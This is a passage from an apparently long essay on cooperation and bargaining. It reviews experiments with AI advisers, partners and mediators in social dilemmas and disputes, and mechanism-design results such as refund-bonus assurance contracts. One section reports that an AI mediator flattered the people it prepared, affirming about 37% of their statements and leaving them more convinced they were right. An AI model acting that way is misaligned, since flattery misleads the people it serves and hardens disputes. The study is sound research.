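The researchers tested whether the suspicion was justified by describing the games to two chatbots, 100 times each. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing to the public good in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving nothing in 43 and everything in 54. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT advised zero hours in 81 cases, while Gemini advised the full 20 hours in 95.

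If one member of a weakest-link group follows ChatGPT's usual advice and the other three follow Gemini's, the three put in 20 hours each and end up with no coins, while the fourth keeps 20. Newer models may give better advice, but as long as people consult different ones in private, nobody can be sure what the others have heard. Atella-Suri and Kube suggest that a common recommendation, or a rule that people must disclose their use of AI, might remove some of the doubt, but they have not tested either idea.

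They also describe earlier experiments with mixed results. Shen and colleagues (2025) let some players consult a chatbot in a trust game and a prisoner's dilemma. Overall cooperation did not change significantly, but players without the chatbot saw those who had it as more competitive and less warm. In another experiment, advice from generative AI raised contributions to a public good, though less than human advice did, so advice does not always fail in free-rider problems.

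Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, studied groups that mixed people with AI agents and found that the group's behaviour predicted cooperation, but labelling a member as AI did not. This is compatible with the Bonn result, because the Bonn players decided once, without seeing what the others did, and so had only a label to judge by.

### Chatting with an AI partner

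The largest gain in any of these experiments came from an AI system that was a player. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people at two British universities played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. In each round, both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. Each person played seven matches. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a match lasted five rounds on average.

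The chance of another round can make cooperation the better choice. If your partner cooperates until you defect, and then defects for the rest of the match, cooperating throughout earns you 30 points a round for an expected five rounds, or 150. Defecting at once earns you 37, then 17 a round for an expected four more rounds, or 105 in total. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is mutual defection. If your partner is either this type or one who always defects, cooperating is worth trying when you think the first type is more than about 27% likely.

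Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One chat with the AI partner before each match raised this to 84%, and a chat before every round raised it to 85%. People who chatted with a human partner before every round cooperated 76% of the time. That 8-point gap shrank to 3 points in the last three matches, too little to distinguish from chance.

GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in roughly 90% or more of matches, with or without chat, whereas only 58% of people did so without chat. When cooperation broke down in the matches without chat, the person had almost always defected first. Conversation mostly stopped people from exploiting or needlessly distrusting a cooperative partner. In pooled data for people and the model, players who said they would cooperate if their partner did kept their word in at least 94% of cases, but players carried out threats to punish only half the time.

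The no-chat sessions took place at a different university from the sessions in which people chatted with the AI, which could explain a few points of the difference but hardly 35. The experiment does not show whether any of the effect carries over to dealings between people, since learning to trust GPT-5.2 teaches a person nothing about their neighbours. Møller and colleagues count an earlier version of this study among the experiments that found little or no effect, so their list is a little less discouraging than it seems.

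### What separates the successes from the failures

Møller and colleagues propose that persuasion may work where information does not, but their experiment cannot confirm this because it had no AI adviser that only informed people. The closest condition was the static message, which differed from the AI advisers both in what it said and in being a fixed text. Still, the idea fits groups that already know the solution. Everyone in the flood game knew that 30 tokens would stop the flood, so there was little left to explain about the problem.

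The type of game looks at least as important. For each game, one can calculate how confident a player must be that the others will cooperate for cooperating to have the higher expected earnings. In the weakest-link game, for example, a player who works 20 hours earns 32 coins if the other three do the same and nothing if one of them does no work. Keeping everything earns a certain 20 coins, so the player must be more than 62.5% confident that the others will cooperate.

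| Game | Confidence needed | What the AI system did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma (Anwar and Georgalos) | 27% | Chatted as the partner | Cooperation rose from 49% to 84% |
| Flood game (Møller and colleagues) | 38% | Advised each player to give more | Targets met rose from 3.75 to 4.29 or 4.20 |
| Weakest-link game (Atella-Suri and Kube) | 63% | Might be advising other players | Effort fell from 12.62 to 10.40 hours |
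| Public goods game (Atella-Suri and Kube) | No amount is enough | Might be advising other players | Contributions fell from 9.53 to 7.39 tokens |

AI systems helped in the two games where moderate confidence is enough, as one would expect if conversation works mainly by making people a little more hopeful about each other. But the AI system's role also differs between games, so the table can't show whether the game or the role matters more. A selfish adviser in the flood game did great harm at the same 38%.

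The difference between a partner and an adviser probably explains much of the rest. A partner can promise to act a certain way and visibly keep the promise. An adviser can only talk about what other people may do, and the advisers in the flood game did not know. Yet the software had every player's first choice before anyone made a final one. If it had shown the group the total of those first choices, it would have acted as a mediator and given players the one piece of information they lack in an assurance problem, which is what the others intend to do. Møller and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which players of such a game announced their intended contributions to one another and coordinated much better as a result, especially when some were richer than others.

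How long these gains would last is harder to judge. The gain from chatting with an AI partner lasted through all seven matches, while the gain from a cooperative adviser barely lasted beyond the first round or two. But the Bonn experiment was designed to take about 20 minutes and the British sessions took less than 40, whereas a fishing agreement has to hold for years.

One of the 976 ways to divide the burden in the flood game was also obvious, whereas the dike village has no obvious division. All the players started with the same 10 tokens and faced the same flood, and the researchers told the advisers that a fair share was six tokens.

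## AI mediators in disputes over who gives up what

Human mediators are paid to help settle disputes like the one in the dike village, where everyone agrees that some deal would be better than none but people disagree about which deal to make.

### What a mediator adds

Suppose two countries, A and B, have to settle who gets an extra fishing quota and who may fish a rich ground on their shared border. Each divides 100 points between the two issues according to how much it cares about each. A gives the quota 70 points and the ground 30, and B does the reverse.

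| Deal | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Split both issues down the middle | 50 | 50 |
| A takes the quota, B takes the ground | 70 | 70 |
| B takes the ground and half the quota | 35 | 85 |

The trade in the second row beats the split for both countries, but they may never find it. To propose it, A would have to admit that it doesn't care much about the ground. B could then demand the ground for nothing and keep arguing about the quota, which leads to the third row. A mediator can ask each country in private what matters most to it, compare the answers and suggest the trade, so neither has to reveal its priorities to the other.

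A mediator can also propose a compromise that neither side dares to offer first. Suppose two countries each publicly demand 60% of the quota but would accept 50%. The mediator can suggest 50% to both as its own idea, ask each for a private yes or no, and announce the answers only if both say yes. A country that refuses never learns whether the other would have agreed.

Mediators also calm people down. Angry people look less hard for trades, and they sometimes reject a deal that would suit them just to spite the other side.

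### A quarrel over a basketball jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, tested how well an AI system mediates a dispute. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play an online seller. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and said the wrong one had arrived. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing, and each had posted a bad review of the other. The buyer and seller had to settle the refund, both reviews and who should apologise.

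Before the chat, each seller divided 100 points among these issues. Sellers who made a deal could earn a bonus of up to $3, depending on how much they got of what they wanted, while those who walked away earned nothing. The buyer was always the language model GPT-4o. The researchers based its fixed priorities on the averages of earlier human buyers, with the refund as the top priority.

Of the sellers, 59 had no mediator, 55 had an AI mediator and 50 had a human one. The human mediators were also online recruits, with a page of instructions and no training. The AI mediator followed the same instructions. A small model read every message and rated the dispute's need for help from one to ten. When the rating passed seven, a larger model wrote a message. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' priorities.

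| | AI mediator | No mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes that ended with somebody walking away | 47.3% | 54.2% | 58.0% |
| Seller's negative emotion around each intervention | Fell from 0.24 to 0.18 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Openings to speak that the mediator used to suggest a trade | 38% | | 7% |

The clearest effect is on emotion. Heated exchanges often cool down on their own, so the researchers had the small model mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. They found no significant drop in negative emotion at those points. However, another language model scored the emotions, and its scores matched human readers' moderately well for anger but hardly at all for fear and sadness, which the measure also included.

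The AI mediator did not significantly reduce the number of failed disputes. The seven-point gap between disputes with an AI mediator and those with none amounts to about four disputes, and an experiment would need roughly 800 disputes per group to detect a gap that small reliably. About half of the disputes failed, even though nobody earned anything from a failed dispute. In one of these, a human mediator suggested a refund in return for the jersey, and both sides accepted. They then disagreed over the apology, and the seller ended the exchange with "I don't negotiate with customers like this".

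Hale and Gratch also looked at joint gains, the total points that the buyer and seller got from the outcome. The AI mediator did better relative to the human mediators when the two sides' priorities differed more, which left more room for a trade. This result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The comparison left out unmediated disputes, so it cannot show that an AI mediator finds more joint gains than no mediator.

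The AI mediator typically offered a choice of packages, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid the postage, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it and both sides updated their reviews. The human mediators were more likely to say that both sides would have to compromise, though trained mediators would surely have done better than that.

An AI mediator can also intervene too much. In *PROMEDIATE*, Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School with language models playing all the parties. When the parties were stubborn, their agreement score rose 10.7 points with an AI mediator designed to spot breakdowns in the discussion and 6.8 points without a mediator. When the parties preferred to avoid the hard topics and settle the easy ones first, the score rose 13.3 points with the same mediator and 17.5 without it. Language models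 agree with one another more readily than people do, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, it makes sense that interruptions help people who are stuck and distract people who are making progress.

### Who makes the offer

In Hale and Gratch's experiment, the AI mediator could only make suggestions. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for an AI system to help people bargain, one of which was to make the offers itself. The 243 participants played in 81 groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each player knew only their own values. On each turn, one player made an offer, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined.

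Each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each. An adviser recommended a move and gave reasons. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move, and the player could not veto it. The same model powered all three, and players could choose not to use the help on any turn.

In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people without AI achieved about 54% of the largest possible total gain. Groups with access to the adviser also achieved 54%, while those with the coach achieved 56% and those with the delegate 62%. The delegate's result was significant on its own (p = 0.034) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). The comparison is also weaker than one within a single experiment because the groups without AI played at a different time.

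The delegate's advantage likely arose because people made timid offers. They preferred one-for-one swaps, which look fair but often leave most of the possible gain unrealized. The delegate offered larger, lopsided trades that were worth more to the person receiving them. This seems to have helped even the players in those games who never let the delegate make an offer. They each got 21.8% of the possible gain, compared with 17.9% for players in the groups without AI, though this difference was not significant after correction either.

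The adviser suggested the same good offers, but players sent them unchanged only about 71% of the time. Players still liked the adviser best. When asked which kind of help they would choose for another game, 44% picked the adviser and 19% picked the delegate, and many of those who preferred the adviser said they wanted to stay in control. I expect ministers and union negotiators to want control even more than people trading chips in a game, and to have better reasons for it.

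### Preparing one side in private

A survey of more than 1,000 mediators found that 34% in civil cases and 61% in family cases did not talk with each side separately before everyone met. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites the survey as a reason to give this task to an AI system, which could prepare all the parties at once.

In their first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional flatmates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked for eight to ten minutes with an AI mediator and 18 with a professional human mediator. Afterwards, both groups trusted the mediator more than before and were more confident of a good outcome for everyone. The AI inferred the students' priorities more accurately, with an average error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the professionals.

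But the AI mediator flattered people, with about 37% of its messages affirming what the student had said, compared with 19% of the professionals' messages. Afterwards, students who had talked with the AI mediator rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked with a human rated them as less important. If an AI mediator did this to every party, they would all start negotiating a little more convinced that they were right.

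Bergen and Kraus then instructed the system to challenge vague answers and to ask how the flatmates might see things. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 17%, but trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. Perhaps people trust a program partly because it agrees with them. Neither study included a negotiation, so nobody knows whether the preparation would have led to better deals.

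### What hidden interests cost

The mediators in these experiments had an easier task than most mediators have. In Hale and Gratch's work, the mediator could see both sides' priorities, and Bergen and Kraus's students had no reason to hide their own. In a real dispute, people often gain by misleading the mediator.

Suppose the mediator's rule is to give countries A and B the same number of points, and as many as possible. If both are honest, each gets 70. Now suppose A claims to care more about the ground, giving it 60 points and the quota 40, while B tells the truth. The mediator will give A the whole quota and about a quarter of the ground, which would be worth 54 points to each country if A's figures were true. In fact A gets 77 points, 7 more than it would get by being honest, and B gets 54. If B tells the mirror-image lie too, the mediator will give the ground to A and the quota to B.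 Each then gets 30 points, which is worse than splitting everything down the middle.

A cleverer mediator can reduce this problem but can't always remove it. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for the simplest bargain there is, with one seller, one buyer and one object. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but not what it is worth to the other. Ideally, a scheme for settling the bargain would meet four conditions:

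- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.
- Neither side can gain by lying if the other is honest.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside has to put in money.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no scheme meets all four conditions when the two sides' ranges of possible values overlap, so that nobody can be sure in advance whether a deal is worth making.

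The theorem applies to any way of bargaining, including haggling, sealed offers and two AI delegates arguing at high speed. For each of these, one can imagine a mediator who asks each side for its true value and then makes the moves that side would have made for itself. Neither side has a reason to lie to this mediator, because the mediator already bluffs on its behalf. So if every scheme in which each side does best by telling the truth falls short, every other kind of bargaining does too, at least among people who play their best strategies.

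Suppose the object is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 euros to the seller, and likewise to the buyer. Under any scheme that meets the last three conditions, the buyer's value must exceed the seller's by at least 50 euros on average in the deals that go through. If every worthwhile deal went through, the average gap would be only 33 euros. The mediator therefore has to block some worthwhile deals, and does the least harm by blocking those with the smallest gaps. When it blocks every deal with a gap below 25 euros, the average gap in the remaining deals is exactly 50 euros.

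Under the best honest scheme, the parties therefore trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range. With values measured from 0 to 1, the expected gain is 9/64, out of a possible 1/6. The table gives these figures in euros, along with those for two other ways to run the bargain.

| Scheme | When the object changes hands | Share of worthwhile deals made | Average gain per pair |
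|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible ideal | Buyer's value is higher | 100% | €16.70 |
| Best honest scheme | Buyer's value is higher by €25 or more | 56% | €14.10 |
| Mediator names a price of €50 | Both accept the price | 50% | €12.50 |
| Broker maximises its own profit | Buyer's value is higher by €50 or more | 25% | €8.30, half of it for the broker |

Nearly half of the worthwhile deals fail under the best scheme, but they are the ones with the smallest gains, so the pair loses only about 16% of the possible gain. People can reach the same result without a mediator by making sealed offers and splitting the difference, if both shade their offers in the best way. A seller who values the object at 50 euros then asks for about 58 and a buyer who values it at 70 offers 55, so they don't trade, although a deal would have gained them 20 euros in total.

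The last row matters to anyone who plans to buy mediation from a company, because a broker who controls the only channel between the two sides profits most by blocking three quarters of the worthwhile deals. An outside sponsor could instead pay both sides enough to make honesty worthwhile, but the smallest payment that works averages 16.70 euros, as much as the whole gain from trade.

The loss can be larger when the values follow another pattern. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best scheme always secures at least half of the possible gain, and that no better guarantee exists. The impossibility theorem also assumes that people are expert strategists. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, instead modeled people who think only a step or two ahead, as most players do in experiments. The impossibility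 no longer holds in general for such people, but their reasons to hide their values still limit how many worthwhile deals go through. When the mediator could not tell how far ahead each side was thinking, and the scheme had to make honesty everyone's best choice, the best approach was to name a price and let both sides accept or refuse it.

This limit does not apply to two parties who already know a deal exists. If every seller would accept 40 euros and every buyer would pay at least 60, a mediator can propose 50 and both can accept. Many groups that accept that some deal is better than none are in this position. A good mediator may be enough for two such parties, provided neither keeps holding out for a larger share.

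An AI system might also get round the theorem by working out people's interests without being told. Bergen and Kraus's system, which read students better than professionals did, is a small step towards this. But people who know that a program is looking for the lowest offer they would accept will probably choose their words more carefully, and many will refuse to talk to it.

### Bargaining among thousands of people

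Some people expect AI to make bargaining possible on a far larger scale. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a factory and a neighbour bothered by its smoke could strike a private deal without regulation. The neighbour would pay for cleaner air if it was worth more to them than the pollution was worth to the factory, or accept money to put up with the smoke if it wasn't. In practice, the transaction costs of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing the result usually exceed the value of the deal.

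Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could nearly eliminate the transaction costs of bargaining. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay imagines a world where everyone has an AI delegate that knows what they want and negotiates with millions of other delegates. If your child has asthma, your delegate quotes passing diesel trucks a high price for using your street, and each truck's delegate pays it or picks another route. When a factory wants to pollute more, the delegates of 10,000 residents immediately agree on a joint price. A developer who wants to put up an ugly building has to find the price at which every homeowner would agree.

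Others share parts of this hope. In a plan for a research programme at ARIA, a British government funding agency, Obadia (2026) expects AI agents to act as people's "faithful representatives", negotiating and checking agreements cheaply. *The Coasean Singularity*, a study of AI agents in digital markets, also predicts a dramatic fall in transaction costs, though it adds that much depends on whether the agents work within one company's platform or across several.

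Lowering the transaction costs of bargaining would surely help. A deal that would bring each of 1,000 people 20 euros isn't worth an evening meeting, but it may well be worth a few seconds of a program's time. However, people also have reasons to hide what they would accept, and this obstacle grows with the size of the group.

*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) analyses yes-or-no decisions that everyone must approve, where each person privately knows how much they would gain or lose. As the group grows, the chance that it agrees to a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero. For example, 1,000 neighbours might be able to build a park for 40 euros each. Each neighbour values the park at somewhere between 0 and 100 euros, and everyone knows that the average is about 50, so the park is worth building. But one neighbour's answer will almost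 never decide whether it gets built, so each can claim to be indifferent and ask to pay nothing. A mediator who needs everyone's consent can't charge people who say the park is worthless to them. At this size, the bargaining problem has more or less become a free-rider problem, which faster negotiation doesn't solve.

Krier anticipates that some people will hold out for absurd prices and suggests that homeowners form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest price they would accept, and the software turns the entries into one offer to the developer. Krier argues that nobody gains by exaggerating, because everyone gets the same price if the deal goes through.

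If every homeowner must agree to a common price, it has to satisfy the most reluctant one, who gains by exaggerating. Even if everyone is honest, the price can be too high for a worthwhile project to go ahead. Suppose the minimum amounts that 100 homeowners would accept are spread evenly between 0 and 10,000 euros. These add up to about 500,000 euros, but the most reluctant homeowner wants about 9,900, so the developer would have to pay 990,000 in total. A building worth 700,000 to the developer is never built, although that money could have left every homeowner better off.

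Krier also proposes penalties for hold-outs. People who keep naming extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim, and a group that blocks a project would compensate those who lose out as a result. These measures could work, since people exaggerate less when they have to pay for it. But a homeowner who has to pay for refusing is no longer free to refuse, and somebody needs the authority to impose the fee. Krier accepts a large role for the state, mostly in defining rights and enforcing contracts. To deal with hold-outs, the state would probably also have to limit people's right to refuse, as governments do now when they tax people to build parks.

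Wealth also distorts these bargains. Krier gives the example of a poor farmer who sells the right to pollute to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash at once, whether or not the sale is efficient. Similarly, the price a family asks for clean air depends on its rent as well as its child's asthma. A reader commenting on the essay on the Cosmos Institute's site adds that contracts for everything may favour whoever has the better AI agent, which probably means the rich. Krier expects good agents to become as widespread as good phones, and suggests public vouchers or a basic allowance of computing power for people who can't afford one. This would narrow the gap between agents, but it would not give the farmer more money.

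The hardest objection for groups like the mackerel states is that bargaining depends on knowing who has which rights. Two neighbours bargaining over noise first need to know whether one has a right to make it or the other has a right to quiet, because that decides who pays whom. Krier thinks centuries of law have settled most such questions and that democratic politics should settle the rest.

Who holds the rights at the start can also determine whether an efficient deal is possible. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* (1987) proves that partners with private values can always pass a shared asset to the one who values it most, provided that no partner's initial share is too large. Suppose two partners own half each, and the asset is again equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 euros to either. Each names a value, and the one who names the higher figure buys the other's half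 for a third of that figure. Honesty is each partner's best choice if the other is honest, because neither knows whether they will be buying or selling, and so neither knows whether to overstate or understate their value.

That is encouraging for people who share something roughly equally, but it depends on agreement about the shares, which the mackerel states lack. Until they all accept a starting division, their delegates, human or AI, have no agreed shares to trade.

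## Pledges that bind only if enough others pledge

Suppose the ten households have agreed to pay 600 euros each, and the contractor won't build anything until all ten have paid. Each household now worries only that a neighbour will back out after it has paid. An assurance contract removes that worry by having the households pay a notary, who gives the money to the contractor if all ten have paid by the end of the month and otherwise returns it. Crowdfunding sites such as Kickstarter work this way and have raised billions of dollars, according to Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017).

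### Refunds and refund bonuses

Let *p* be the chance that all nine neighbours pledge. Without refunds, a household should pay only if *p* is above 0.6. With refunds, it gains 400 if everyone pledges and gets its money back otherwise, so its expected gain is *p* × 400 and it cannot lose money.

The dike may still not be built. If two neighbours don't pledge, a third household gets nothing whether or not it pledges, so nobody pledging is still an equilibrium. A small nuisance is enough to keep the village there. If visiting the notary takes an evening that a household values at 5 euros, the household should go only when *p* is above 1.25%.

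The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy, the dominant assurance contract. The contractor promises everyone who pledges their money back plus a refund bonus if the pledges fall short. With a bonus of 50 euros, a household that puts the chance of success at *p* expects *p* × 400 + (1 − *p*) × 50 euros from pledging. That comes to 50 euros if it is sure the plan will fail, 225 if the odds are even and 400 if it is sure of success. A household that stays out gets nothing either way. Pledging is therefore a dominant strategy, the best choice whatever the others do, as Tabarrok (1998) showed in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*. If all ten households see this, they all pledge, and the contractor never pays a bonus.

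The contractor takes on the risk in return for a profit. At a price of 620 euros per household, for example, the contractor keeps 200 euros after paying for the dike. If one household refuses, the contractor owes the other nine a total of 450 euros in bonuses, so the offer makes money on average only if it succeeds more than 69% of the time.

A bonus can also attract people who don't want the project. An upland household that values the dike at 400 euros would lose 200 by paying 600. But if it thinks the chance of success is below 20%, it does better to pledge and hope to collect the 50-euro bonus.

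Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk by Tabarrok, recommends these contracts when people know which public good they want and only need to contribute.

### Twelve households and ten payers

So far every pledge has been essential, which prevented free riding. Suppose two more families move in behind the planned dike. The dike still costs 6,000 euros and saves each household 1,000, and the bonus is still 50. The contractor will now build if at least ten of the twelve households pledge 600 each.

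| How many of the other eleven pledge | Household pledges | Household stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or fewer | 50 | 0 |
| 9 | 400 | 0 |
| 10 or 11 | 400 | 1,000 |

Pledging is no longer best in every row, because a household that expects ten others to pledge gains 600 by staying out. With the bonus, any household outside still gains by joining if nine or fewer have pledged, so failure cannot be an equilibrium. The stable outcomes are those in which exactly ten households pay and two ride free. There are 66 ways to choose the two, and every household would prefer to be one of them.

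If the households can't settle which of them get to stay out, they may still fail. If all twelve pledge with the same probability, set so that pledging and staying out are worth the same, that probability is about 76%, and ten or more pledge only about 43% of the time. Without the bonus, the figures are about 73% and 33%.

The contractor could instead ask for all twelve pledges, at 500 euros each, which makes pledging the best choice again. But then any household can block the dike, out of spite or for some private reason. This problem is worse in larger groups, where somebody almost certainly values the dike at less than their share of the cost, or claims to.

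### Experiments with refund bonuses

Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, tested the idea on 280 undergraduates at Purdue University. Groups of ten had two minutes to fund a project that needed 300 experimental dollars (50 of which made one real dollar). Each student privately learned how much the project was worth to them, a random amount from 20 to 100, which they would receive if the group reached the target, even if they had pledged nothing. A project's total value to the group averaged 600 and was never below 469, so every project was worth funding. Students could pledge as often as they liked and saw every pledge immediately, but could not take one back. Each group always had two projects on screen, with different bonus rules.

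Some projects offered a plain refund, some added a bonus of 20% of the student's pledge, and some paid that bonus only on pledges made in the first minute.

| | Plain refund | Bonus at any time | Bonus in first minute only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 154 of 230 (67.0%) |
| Average shortfall of failed projects | 86 | 29 | 50 |
| Average bonuses paid per project | 0 | 21 | 13 |
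| Fundraiser's average return if the project really costs 273 | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| Fundraiser's average return if it really costs 250 | 25 | 17 | 32 |

Both kinds of bonus raised the success rate significantly, and the difference between them could be chance. Bonuses also led some would-be free riders to contribute. In failed projects without a bonus, 22% of students gave nothing, compared with 8% in failed projects that offered one. Bonus size seems to matter too, since in a smaller follow-up only 49% of projects with an early bonus of 10% were funded.

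The projects failed in much the same way as the village of twelve. When the bonus was available throughout, 206 of the 220 projects reached a point where one student could have completed the sum and still come out ahead, but only 133 reached the full sum. Students waited for someone else to contribute the rest. Half of the projects that reached this point did so only in the last ten seconds or so, which left little time for anyone to stop waiting and contribute. The early bonus moved this point up to about halfway through the available time.

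These results agree with those of *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2019), but the two experiments share 80 students and so are not independent. The 2021 sessions included no bad projects, by design, so they don't show whether bonuses would also help fund things that people don't want.

### Why so few fundraisers offer them

Tabarrok and his colleagues wanted to run a field experiment with a crowdfunding site, according to *Better Crowdfunding*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes for. In August 2026 he was still citing laboratory experiments as the evidence in another post there, *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer*.

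The LessWrong post *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* argues that these contracts are rare because the people who produce public goods have never heard of them. But Cason and colleagues thank a co-founder of Kickstarter for comments on their paper, so at least one person in crowdfunding knew of the mechanism, and ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

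The table above suggests a more ordinary reason. When a project costs 273 to produce, bonuses at any time cut the fundraiser's average return from 15 to 3, while early bonuses raise it only to 16 and make it vary much more from one project to the next. A fundraiser with little capital would be sensible not to offer bonuses. Early bonuses earn the fundraiser more when the price is further above the cost, but a village association that charges only what the dike costs has no such margin and would need a sponsor to guarantee the bonuses.

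A reader commenting under the LessWrong post also worries that the right price will be hard to set, that people who lose their deposits will stop putting them up, and that those who pledged only for the bonus may try to sabotage a contract that is about to succeed. Another objection under the post is that deflecting an asteroid should not depend on everyone paying, because somebody, perhaps an asteroid worshipper, would surely refuse.

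### "I will if they will"

An assurance contract sets the same condition for everyone. People could also set their own conditions, such as "I will give *x* if the total reaches *y*." Andreas Reischmann and Joerg Oechssler studied a simple version in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (2018). Each person announces "I will contribute if at least *k* people contribute in total", and the largest group whose conditions are all met then contributes.

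Such conditions can overcome even plain free riding. In the village that builds its dike bit by bit, each payment of 600 gives every household another 100 of protection. A household that pays along with six others gains 100, so none can lose money by announcing a *k* of seven or more. If all ten announce "ten", all ten pay and gain 400 each. If one then withdraws, nobody pays and it gains nothing, so it has no reason to withdraw. Without the conditions, each household would do better by not paying, whatever the others did.

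If all ten announce "seven", though, one household can withdraw and gain 900 while the other nine pay. Others will want to do the same until only seven payers are left. Those seven then gain 100 each, while the three free riders gain 700 each. No choice of *k* can protect people against free riders, which takes a strict condition, and also protect the project against a single refusal, which takes a lenient one.

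The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact is an agreement of this kind among American states. Nearly every state gives all its votes in the electoral college, which formally elects the president, to the candidate who wins that state. Members of the compact promise to give theirs to the candidate who wins the most votes nationwide, but only once they together hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes. A state that did this alone would sometimes back a candidate its own voters had rejected, usually for no benefit. Under the compact, members don't change how they award their votes until they have enough to decide the election, so other states cannot undermine the agreement by free riding. The compact also delays any withdrawal made in the last six months of a president's term until the next president has taken office, so a member cannot leave in that period because it dislikes the likely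 winner.

Maryland joined first, in 2007. By the end of 2024 the members were 17 states and the District of Columbia, with 209 electoral votes, and all of them had voted for the Democratic candidate that year. The condition reassures states that want a national popular vote but does nothing to persuade those that prefer the present system.

### What an AI mediator could add

Few people think in terms of *k*. A skipper is more likely to say, "I'll stay in port in April if the two big trawlers do, and if I can still pay my crew." A language model could turn that into a precise condition, read it back for the skipper to correct, and do the same for 200 others. The skipper has to check the result because a misread pledge, unlike a misread opinion, costs money.

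Finding the conditions that fit together then takes only a short ordinary program. It assumes that everyone will give, strikes out anyone whose condition fails, adds up what is left, and repeats until nobody else drops out. Suppose ten households offer the following towards the 6,000-euro dike:

- Each of five lowland households will give 900 if the total reaches 6,000.
- Each of three upland households will give 300 if the total reaches 5,500.
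- One upland household will give 300 if every household gives something.
- The last upland household refuses to give anything.

One household's refusal to give 300 euros leaves 5,700 euros in pledges. The upland household, which pledged on the condition that everyone give something, then drops out, leaving 5,400. As a result, the conditions on all the other pledges fail too, and the village collects nothing.

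A mediator that could see all ten answers might notice that the plan was close. If each lowland household gave 1,020 instead of 900, and the three willing upland households gave their 300, the total would reach 6,000. The lowland households value the dike at 1,600 each, so they would still gain 580 each. No household could have found this plan alone, but it is unfair to the lowland households, who might well refuse. And once people learn that the mediator asks the most generous households for more, they will make smaller first offers.

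The program fails when somebody wants to do the opposite of a neighbour. If A wants to pay exactly when B does, and B wants to pay exactly when A doesn't, no outcome satisfies both. A language model might help by asking B why they want to do the opposite of A.

Secrecy could matter more than any of this. If a household publicly offers 900 euros and the plan collapses, its neighbours have learned that the dike is worth at least 900 euros to it, and they will remember this at the next meeting. As with the private yes or no on the fishing quota, a mediator can keep the offers private and announce them only if they add up to a workable plan. People who fear revealing how much they would pay can then make an offer, because it stays private if the plan fails.

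The parties have to trust whoever runs the mediator. One proposed solution is to run a language model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip. Even the machine's owner cannot read its contents, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Each party sends an encrypted statement of its position, the actions it would take and the limits it could not accept. The model outputs either the terms of a possible deal or a statement that no deal is possible, and then everything is deleted.

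Running the mediator on a sealed chip would still leak some private information. When only two parties take part and the answer is "no deal", each can infer that the other refused its offer. If they can try again, one party can improve its offer a little each time until the answer changes, which reveals the other's limit. To prevent this, the mediator would have to restrict the number of attempts or include enough parties that a failure doesn't reveal who refused. The chip also cannot stop anyone from lying to the model or breaking the deal later.

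Nobody appears to have tested such a system on people. The experiments on refund bonuses used a plain screen with a running total, and the AI mediators that researchers have tested collected opinions or suggested compromises but did not take binding pledges.

### AI developers who would slow down if their rivals did

AI companies have recently made conditional offers of their own. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, which makes Claude, called for developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he also warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably.

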